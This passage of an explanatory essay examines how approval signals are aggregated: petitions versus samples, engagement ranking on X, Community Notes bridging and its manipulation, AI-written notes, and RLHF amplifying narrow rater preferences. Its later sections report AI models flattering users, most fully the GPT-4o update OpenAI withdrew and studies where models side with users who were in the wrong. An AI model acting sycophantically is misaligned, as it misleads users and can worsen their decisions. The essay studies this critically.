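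The tool also handled arguments missing from its list poorly. It labelled 47 responses "Other", while the reviewers used that label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added the label, the tool had recorded that the person gave no reason. Some of these were reviewer errors, and the reviewers later felt that a longer, earlier list of themes had covered most of the gaps. Still, the tool missed some new arguments, which an agency has good reason to want.

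Ranking themes by frequency would lose information even if every response were labelled correctly. Suppose 1,500 of 2,000 responses say that cosmetic injections should be safer, and one burns surgeon points out that the draft law would accidentally ban a treatment for scars. Her point comes last in the ranking, though it is the most likely to change the draft. An organised campaign, meanwhile, moves a theme up the ranking by sending the same letter many times.

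A better summary would give the counts, report campaign letters separately, and list every distinct argument with the best evidence for it, including arguments that only one person made. The water review team moved toward this by also reading stakeholders' responses by hand. In the United States, leaving out an argument could have legal consequences. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a warning from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. A rule would be especially open to challenge if the agency's software had dropped an objection that the agency was required to answer.

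### Fifty thousand signatures and a sample of a thousand

Even a perfect summary describes only the people who responded. Imagine a city of two million adults where 50,000 sign a petition to close the centre to cars on Sundays. If all the signatures are genuine, then

signatures = adults × share in favour × share of supporters who sign

The signers are 2.5% of the city's adults. Support is about 17% if 15% of supporters signed, but about 83% if only 3% did. The signature count does not show which is closer to the truth, because the share of supporters who sign depends on how widely the organisers promoted the petition and how easy it was to sign.

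Suppose the city asks 1,000 adults chosen at random, and 400 are in favour. The estimate is 40%, with a margin of error of about three points. The sample is one-fiftieth the size of the petition, but it includes opponents and people who don't care.

Letting opponents respond too would not make the larger count reliable. Suppose the city runs an online vote that anyone can join, and true support is 40%. If 3.5% of supporters and 1.8% of opponents take part, the result is about 28,000 votes to 22,000, or 56% in favour. The usual formula for a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.4 points, but the actual error is 16 points. That is about the standard error of a random sample of nine people, so by this measure the 50,000 votes are about as accurate as nine randomly chosen ones. Doubling the turnout would not reduce the error if supporters remained twice as likely to vote.

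A sample has this advantage only if most of the people in it answer. When the South Coast air district wrote to 172 people and heard from five, those five were another self-selected group. People in a sample can also give opinions they formed on the spot, about a proposal they had never heard of.

### OpenAI's panel on the Model Spec

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and drafted possible changes where they did not.

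OpenAI adopted some of these changes. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of large-scale individualised persuasion. It postponed a change on erotica for consenting adults, saying this needed more research and product work.

Choosing whom to ask makes it much harder for a campaign to fill the panel with its supporters. But a global panel of a thousand people would include few from any one place. If 50 came from a particular country, the margin of error for that country would be about 14 percentage points, even with perfectly random selection.

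The panel's answers gave OpenAI a reason to reconsider parts of the text, much as signatures do in the UK Parliament, and the company kept the final decision. That seems defensible in the political case, because someone who reads a single tailored message can say whether they find it acceptable but has little basis for predicting how millions of them would affect an election. The danger is that a company will adopt only the suggestions it finds convenient. If it publishes which suggestions it refused and why, outsiders can at least judge whether it has done so.

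### What signatures show about intensity

Defenders of petitions can reply that a poll gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate need. Suppose the city plans to close its only night-time dialysis clinic, which 1,000 residents depend on. These patients make up one in 2,000 adults in the city, so a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults has about a 61% chance of including none of them. The poll might show that 70% of residents support the closure because it saves money. A petition from the patients would alert the city to a serious harm that the poll had missed.

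This is a good reason to keep petitions, but a signature is evidence of intensity only to the extent that signing takes effort. California state senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the state's 2026 law, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public participation has relied on people having to make some effort to show their opinion, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. A detailed two-page letter used to suggest that somebody had given up an evening to write it, but now it may have taken a minute, even if the sender is real and sincere. The roughly 250 people who joined the South Coast board's June meeting gave better evidence of strong feeling, person for person, than the senders of the 20,000 emails.

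Surveys can also measure intensity if they include questions about it. The city could ask people how a closure would affect them, or what they would give up to prevent it, though they would lose nothing by exaggerating. It could also use the petition to discover that dialysis patients have a problem, then interview a random sample of the clinic's patients to learn how many could travel somewhere else at night.

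## Likes on social platforms and ratings that cross political divides

Liking a post takes about a second and hardly any thought, while signing a petition takes a minute. Social platforms collect billions of likes and use them to choose what each person sees next. The total under a post can mislead because early votes attract later ones, as the random-upvote experiment showed. A person's clicks may also be poor evidence of what that person wants, even if they never looked at the total.

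### What a click reveals

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. A platform that ranks posts by likes, replies and viewing time relies on revealed preferences. This is often sensible, since someone who says they want documentaries may actually prefer football.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this approach can fail even if a platform cares only about its users' happiness. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling it would be much safer if the guest had been eating salad.

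Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. While the considered self still wants more, each video is worth *v* to it on average. Each video also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. After each video, there is a chance 1 − *q* that the considered self has had enough. There is also a chance *p* that the impulsive self moves on to the next video before the considered self can decide. An average session then contains 1/(1 − *q*) videos that the user wanted and *p*/(1 − *p*) that the user did not, so

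benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive viewing | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong pull on impulses | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Even stronger pull | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |
| Videos that stay rewarding for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A session of 20 videos looks almost the same to the platform as a session of 19, but it gives the user 20 times the benefit. A user who foresees being worse off on the feed with the strongest pull will not open the app at all. Engagement can therefore rise steadily as a feed becomes harder to leave, then suddenly drop to zero when people delete their accounts.

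Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the real ones, which is open to dispute. Someone may say in a survey that they want policy analysis, because it sounds respectable, yet be happier with jokes. Still, the model gives platforms a reason to find out which of their content is like chips and which is like salad. They need some evidence besides engagement to do that, but they don't have to ignore clicks or remove everything that appeals to impulse.

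### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence from 806 Twitter users in the United States for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

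Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. They described the emotions in each tweet and their own reactions, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether its author was hostile to the other side.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the most recent tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

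| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking chose political tweets that people wanted less than the ones they would have seen in date order, though it made readers slightly happier overall.

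Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that each reader most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

When several tweets tied on stated preference, the researchers favoured those without hostility towards political opponents. This seemed to help, greatly reducing hostile content without showing people more from their own side. A real platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, including polite ones from the other side that readers might welcome.

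The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured reactions to single tweets. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation. The audit is therefore better evidence about what people want to see than about lasting changes in their attitudes.

### How X ranks posts now

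Twitter became X in July 2023, and its ranking has changed a great deal since the audit. X published the code for a new system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In X's description of the May 2026 version, a model based on Grok, the company's language model, predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways. The system then adds up the predictions:

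score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted chance of that action)

The ranker uses Grok's architecture, but its task is to predict what users will do. X said it had removed every hand-engineered feature and relied on the model instead. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* criticises this design because a model trained on likes, replies and reposts can learn to favour insults and outrage, and outsiders can no longer see this in the code. The 2023 audit makes this concern plausible, but it tested an older system.

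The value of popularity signals depends heavily on how a platform weights them. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm counted a reply as much as 27 retweets and a like half as much as one retweet, according to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. People often reply because a post annoys them, so this weighting was a doubtful guide to what they wanted.

According to Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, the current system also predicts whether a user will mute, block or report an author or choose "not interested". *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's outside reading of the December 2026 code, puts a like at 0.708 points and "not interested" at −55.72. On those figures, a predicted 1.3% chance of "not interested" cancels out a like predicted with certainty. Pressing that button is a direct request for less of something, so the score includes some stated preference. But few people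 use such controls, so the model has to estimate this preference for everyone else.

Mick also found that Grok labels posts that push people to reply. According to X, these posts lose the points for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this step was active. If it works, it could help separate conversations people wanted from replies that a post baited them into.

In October 2026, Elon Musk said X was developing models to better predict how long people would view a post and whether they would finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long article is probably a better sign of interest than liking its headline. But people also read furious arguments to the end, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people also spend longer viewing content that appeals more strongly to their impulses. X could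 ask a random sample of readers whether they were glad to have seen a post, which would test whether better predictions of behaviour were also better predictions of what people want.

### How Community Notes counts ratings

X also runs Community Notes, a rating system that tries to measure something other than popularity. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows the public only notes that pass a test.

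In an early version of the test, 84% of ratings had to be favourable, so a large enough group could push through a note that flattered its own side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which uses bridging, a way of aggregating ratings that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. It predicts every rating with one equation:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

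- The **overall mean** reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
- The **rater intercept** is higher for people who approve of most notes.
- The **rater factor** and **note factor** place people and notes on a scale of viewpoints. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If their signs differ, it lowers the rating.
- The **note intercept** is the approval that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

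The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom on past notes, without data on which party they support. It chooses values that keep the prediction errors small, but it also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible, and gives a note a high intercept only if people with different viewpoints approve of it. For this reason, publication depends on the note's intercept, which must reach 0.40. The note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass some further checks.

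Suppose there are two camps of raters, one of 800 people and one of 200. Note A is approved by 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, and note B by 65% of each. The camps are at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale, and the overall mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.2 for everyone. With so many ratings, the penalties have little effect, so we can ignore them.

For note A, the two camps give two equations:

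0.2 + intercept + factor = 0.9
0.2 + intercept − factor = 0.1

Adding them gives an intercept of 0.30, and subtracting them gives a factor of 0.40. Both camps rate note B 0.65 on average, so its intercept is 0.45 and its factor is 0.

| | Approvals out of 1,000 | Note intercept | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 720 + 20 = 740 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 520 + 130 = 650 | 0.45 | Yes |

The sizes of the camps don't affect the result because zero on the scale lies midway between them. The real algorithm estimates the scale from the ratings, and a zero point closer to the larger camp would give that camp more influence. But note A would rank above note B only if zero lay more than 69% of the way from the smaller camp to the larger.

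Bridging addresses correlated opinions. If 720 people approve of a note because it suits their politics, their approvals may amount to only a few independent judgements of its quality. Political loyalty cannot easily explain approval from both camps, although a mistake they share still could. Because the equation has a single scale of viewpoints, it cannot correct for every way in which people's errors are correlated.

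### Accuracy and delay

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, so its accuracy needs a separate check. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of the examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Other studies it cites found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

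Bridging also did better than the old 84% rule in an experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. In a later survey, the reduction for bridging was 26%. The 41% figure may have been too high because the researchers had used the first survey to choose among several algorithms.

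Community Notes often appear too late or not at all. From 2021 to early 2025, X published only 8.3% of proposed notes, with an average delay of 26 hours, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Most posts have had most of their readers by then.

Much of the delay comes from the penalty on intercepts. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it works like about nine extra ratings of zero:

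note intercept = average leftover approval × *n* / (*n* + 8.97)

Here *n* is the number of ratings, and leftover approval is what remains of each rating after subtracting the other terms. This is shrinkage, as with the adjusted star ratings, but towards zero. Note B has an average of 0.45 and would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40. With 50 ratings it would score 0.38 and stay hidden, even if both camps had liked it equally from the start.

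Laprevotte examined waiting notes that had passed the other main tests. About a third needed only more ratings of the same quality, but many will never get them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

His alternative is to publish a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. On records of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published about 36,000 more, and raters liked the extra notes about as much as those that only X's system published. But it would have missed a quarter of the notes X published, and it would have published the notes common to both systems a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. Requiring less evidence can increase the number of notes published, but it cannot make volunteers rate a note sooner.

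### Resistance to manipulation

A campaign can buy likes from one side, but buying approvals that way would raise the note's factor more than its intercept, so the campaign needs accounts that appear to disagree with one another. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated groups can fake this kind of agreement, and its estimates of the effort required led X to add protections.

Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that dishonest raters could keep chosen notes from appearing when they made up 5–20% of all raters. The system broke down when about 12% of raters consistently marked down good notes, even without coordinating. It normally removes raters who often disagree with the final result, but by then the dishonest raters had begun to change that result.

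The algorithm also made many mistakes when raters were honest. More than 40% of helpful notes stayed unpublished in every realistic simulation, compared with 1.3% in a simpler one where every rater rated every note. Sparse ratings are probably part of the reason. These percentages depend on assumptions about how people rate, so they are better evidence that the method has a weakness than of how large that weakness is on X.

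Other platforms that copy the method have the same weakness. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta first built its notes on X's algorithm and required agreement between people who had usually disagreed. It has published only about 6% of proposed notes.

### When AI systems began writing notes

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes on posts that users had questioned, while leaving the ratings to people. By September 2026, the number of human and AI notes shown each day had risen by 86% in total. The Community Writer, an AI system built by X's Community Notes team, wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, report that it proposed a lasting note first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one.

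Human writers remained important. Of the posts with a published note, 30% had notes only from people, while 42% had notes only from AI systems.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) independently compared 1,614 AI-written notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum gave the AI notes better ratings, even though X labels such notes as AI-written.

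The Community Writer's better ratings may not mean that its notes are more accurate, because the system is optimized for raters' approval. One of its models was trained on what earlier raters found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem likely to fail, and the system can delete a note after as few as three ratings. Rejecting drafts and deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, since the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes but used only 22% of the ratings. But optimizing for approval could teach the system to write notes that merely sound convincing to both sides, and assistants trained on users' approval carry the same risk.

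The Community Writer has some protection against this, because it searches for sources and a separate check compares images and video in a post with those in the cited pages. But Miller and colleagues measured its success by approval, views and speed. The study of vaccine notes checked accuracy but covered an earlier period, so researchers need to do a similar check on AI-written notes.

### True notes that one side rejects

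Bridging can keep a true note from being published because one side dislikes it. Suppose note C correctly reports a court ruling, and 95% of the larger camp approve of it but only 20% of the smaller camp do. It gets 800 approvals, more than either A or B, but its intercept is 0.375, so X doesn't publish it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only on trivial topics.

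They reply that in practice it has produced good notes on contentious political and health questions. Published notes also changed the minds of Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. Both points are encouraging, but they concern only notes that passed the test, so they cannot show how many good notes failed it.

Lowering the threshold would let through note C, but also slanted notes with similar ratings. Distinguishing a true note that one side rejects from a misleading note that one side loves requires evidence beyond the ratings, such as the text of the court ruling.

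A more persuasive reply is that X marks note C as needing more ratings rather than declaring it false, and a professional fact-checker can still publish the same correction elsewhere. This defence works only if readers, including AI systems, don't treat a missing note as a sign that a post is true.

Truong and colleagues cite a finding that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Suppose half the posts with proposed notes are misleading, and X shows notes on 26% of the misleading posts and 2% of the others. A post with a published note then has a 93% chance of being misleading. A post without one still has a 43% chance, only slightly below the original 50%.

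An assistant checking such a post should therefore give a published note considerable weight but conclude almost nothing from the absence of one. X also makes unpublished notes available, so the assistant can check the claim against the court ruling that note C cites.

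## Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Community Writer learns from raters' approval of notes, and a chatbot can learn similarly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on those ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

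### The update and the rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that week and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

To refine a model, OpenAI has it write answers to many prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

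The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and the new reward from users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

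Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

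The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly measured what the training had already rewarded. OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups will tend to do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers had judged the model separately, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggested. Delaying the update while someone wrote a test for flattery would have done little harm.

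OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model praised people too much, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

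OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models earlier, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

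### Pleasing one user and pleasing the whole population

Most research on sycophancy concerns how a model treats the person it is talking to. Population-level sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour whatever wins the most approval across its users, at the expense of accuracy or the users' considered interests. Researchers have no settled definition of it, or of sycophancy in general. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Over 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. The paper's taxonomy separates deference to a user's opinions from flattery of the user as a person, and both categories concern a single user.

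Seeking one user's approval can conflict with following the tastes of users in general. If a user thinks nobody should keep cats as pets, a model that acts only to win her approval agrees with her, while a model that has learned what users in general like tells her how rewarding cats are. With GPT-4o, the two led to the same behavior because users in general liked being agreed with.

Population-level sycophancy also differs from conformity to a reported majority. In the conformity experiments, the peers' answers appeared in the prompt, where a model could discount them and a developer could delete them. Approval ratings used in training don't appear in the conversation, so the user can't see or dispute them, and the developer has to retrain the model or work around their effect with instructions. A model that resists every reported majority could therefore still flatter all its users.

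### How 55% becomes 98%

Training on pooled approval can turn a narrow majority preference into near-universal behaviour. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by asking people which of two answers they prefer. If 55% of raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one, the trained model could give the flattering answer almost every time.

1. **The votes become scores.** Developers train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers. The standard Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the share of raters who prefer an answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is its score minus the other answer's score. For 55%, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.
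2. **The scores guide training.** The developers adjust the chatbot to maximise its average score minus β × drift. Drift measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β, the penalty on drift, is 0.05 here. The penalty keeps the chatbot from chasing the reward model's mistakes too far.
3. **Training settles on new odds.** The best possible result multiplies the starting odds of the flattering answer by exp(gap/β). If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the new odds are exp(0.2007/0.05), or about 55 to 1. The flattering answer's share is now 98.2%.

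The penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from 50% to 98.2% raises the average score by about 0.097, while the penalty for the drift is only 0.030.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result that each answer's final share is proportional to its starting share times *p* raised to the power 1/β, where *p* is the share of raters who prefer it. A penalty of 0.05 thus raises the raters' odds to the twentieth power. Developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, which give these results from an evenly split start:

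| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share if β = 0.1 | If β = 0.05 | If β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 88% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the model always gives the answer with the highest score, even if only a narrow majority preferred it.

The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. The same training raises the share of flattering answers to 86% if the model starts at 10%, but to only 36% if it starts at 1%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero even if most raters would like it.

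These figures describe the end point of ideal training on a single reward. Developers combine several rewards and may stop training earlier, so 98% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o flattered people. But the arithmetic shows why raters' slight preference for flattery can have a large effect.

The same sharpening is useful when the majority is right. If raters are checking a sum and each has a 55% chance of spotting the correct answer, a chatbot that gives that answer 98% of the time is far better than one that gives it 55% of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can filter out random error, and they note that raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time in a widely used set of comparisons. But if the 45% in the minority are people who sincerely want frank answers, they get one only about once in 56 tries. A reward model trained only on the pooled votes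 cannot distinguish noisy judgements from real differences in what people want.

### What pooling does to hidden groups

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's ratings but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training on comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs.

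Suppose raters compare three replies to a weak business plan. The frank reply lists the plan's faults, the gentle reply lists the same faults along with praise, and the flattering reply contains only praise.

| Reply | Rank among 60% of raters | Rank among the other 40% | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Gentle | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Flattering | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

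The gentle reply gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the frank reply to both others. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the gentle reply last. However, if the developers had left out the flattering reply, the frank reply would have beaten the gentle one by 60 to 40. The choice of answers to compare can therefore decide which one wins. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the gentle reply least, its average would fall to 40% and the frank reply would come first.

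A Borda count also loses information about how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80% of users, who lose 1 point each, and is worth 50 points to each of the other 20%. Including it would benefit users by 9.2 points on average, but they would vote 80 to 20 against it. With the penalty from the earlier example, training would remove the information almost entirely.

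The researchers found a related problem in real data, where some raters had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the unsafe answer higher about 4% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on both sets. No rater had voted to make the chatbot less safe, but the pooled data didn't record whether each rater had been judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

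### Evidence that raters reward agreement

The arithmetic works with only a small preference for flattery, and researchers had found one before the GPT-4o update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from the same collection of human ratings. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of approval, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthfulness, so being false counted against a flattering answer.

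The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a short correction 95% of the time. The short corrections gave no explanation, so length and detail may account for much of that result. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

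More recent work suggests that the problem affects a large minority of prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Training on approval can therefore reduce sycophancy overall if raters mostly reward corrections.

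Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone with a misconception may reward an answer that shares it. They did not test this, but it would apply to thumbs-up ratings, which come from the people who asked the questions. A developer could check by having other people rate a sample of the same answers.

### When the approved advice is worse

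Sycophancy is easy to spot when a question has a factual answer, but people also ask chatbots about quarrels and break-ups. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a benchmark for such cases that measures how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image. It compares models' replies with people's replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice. The table shows the averages for eight models.

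| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts or reassures the user | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not changes to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The researchers also used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 42% of the time on average. The human preference datasets the researchers examined also rewarded these socially sycophantic behaviours.

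Comforting people isn't a fault in itself, and the people in the comparison may have been too brusque. The forum's verdict is also a popularity signal, since the researchers took it from the top comment, and early votes can raise a comment's ranking. The verdict is still better evidence than the writer's own approval, because the voters had nothing to gain from excusing the writer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 people, that tested whether sycophantic advice harms those who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit forum had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight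 rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest got one that didn't.

| Effect of the sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | Up 43% and 62% | Up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Down 21% and 28% | Down 10% |

People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither making the replies less warm and human-like nor telling people that an AI had written them significantly changed how the replies affected people's judgement.

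The imagined disputes give clearer evidence of error, because outsiders had judged the behaviour wrong. In the live chats, some participants may have been right, and a critical chatbot could have made them doubt themselves needlessly. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. They also measured what Americans intended to do, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. Even so, a developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would have favoured the replies that made people less willing to mend a quarrel.

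### Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers also compete publicly for approval on Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023 where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Companies and journalists have treated this ranking as a measure of which model is best.

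In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the LMArena leaderboard. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they did not find the model that good, and that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. LMArena's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. They released more than 2,000 of the contested match-ups, added the public version to the site and tightened their policies.

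Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of two million match-ups involving 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 variants before Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking and so has a stake in the rules.

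Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score through luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias vanishes rapidly as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It also said that every developer may test several variants and that *The Leaderboard Illusion* contained factual errors.

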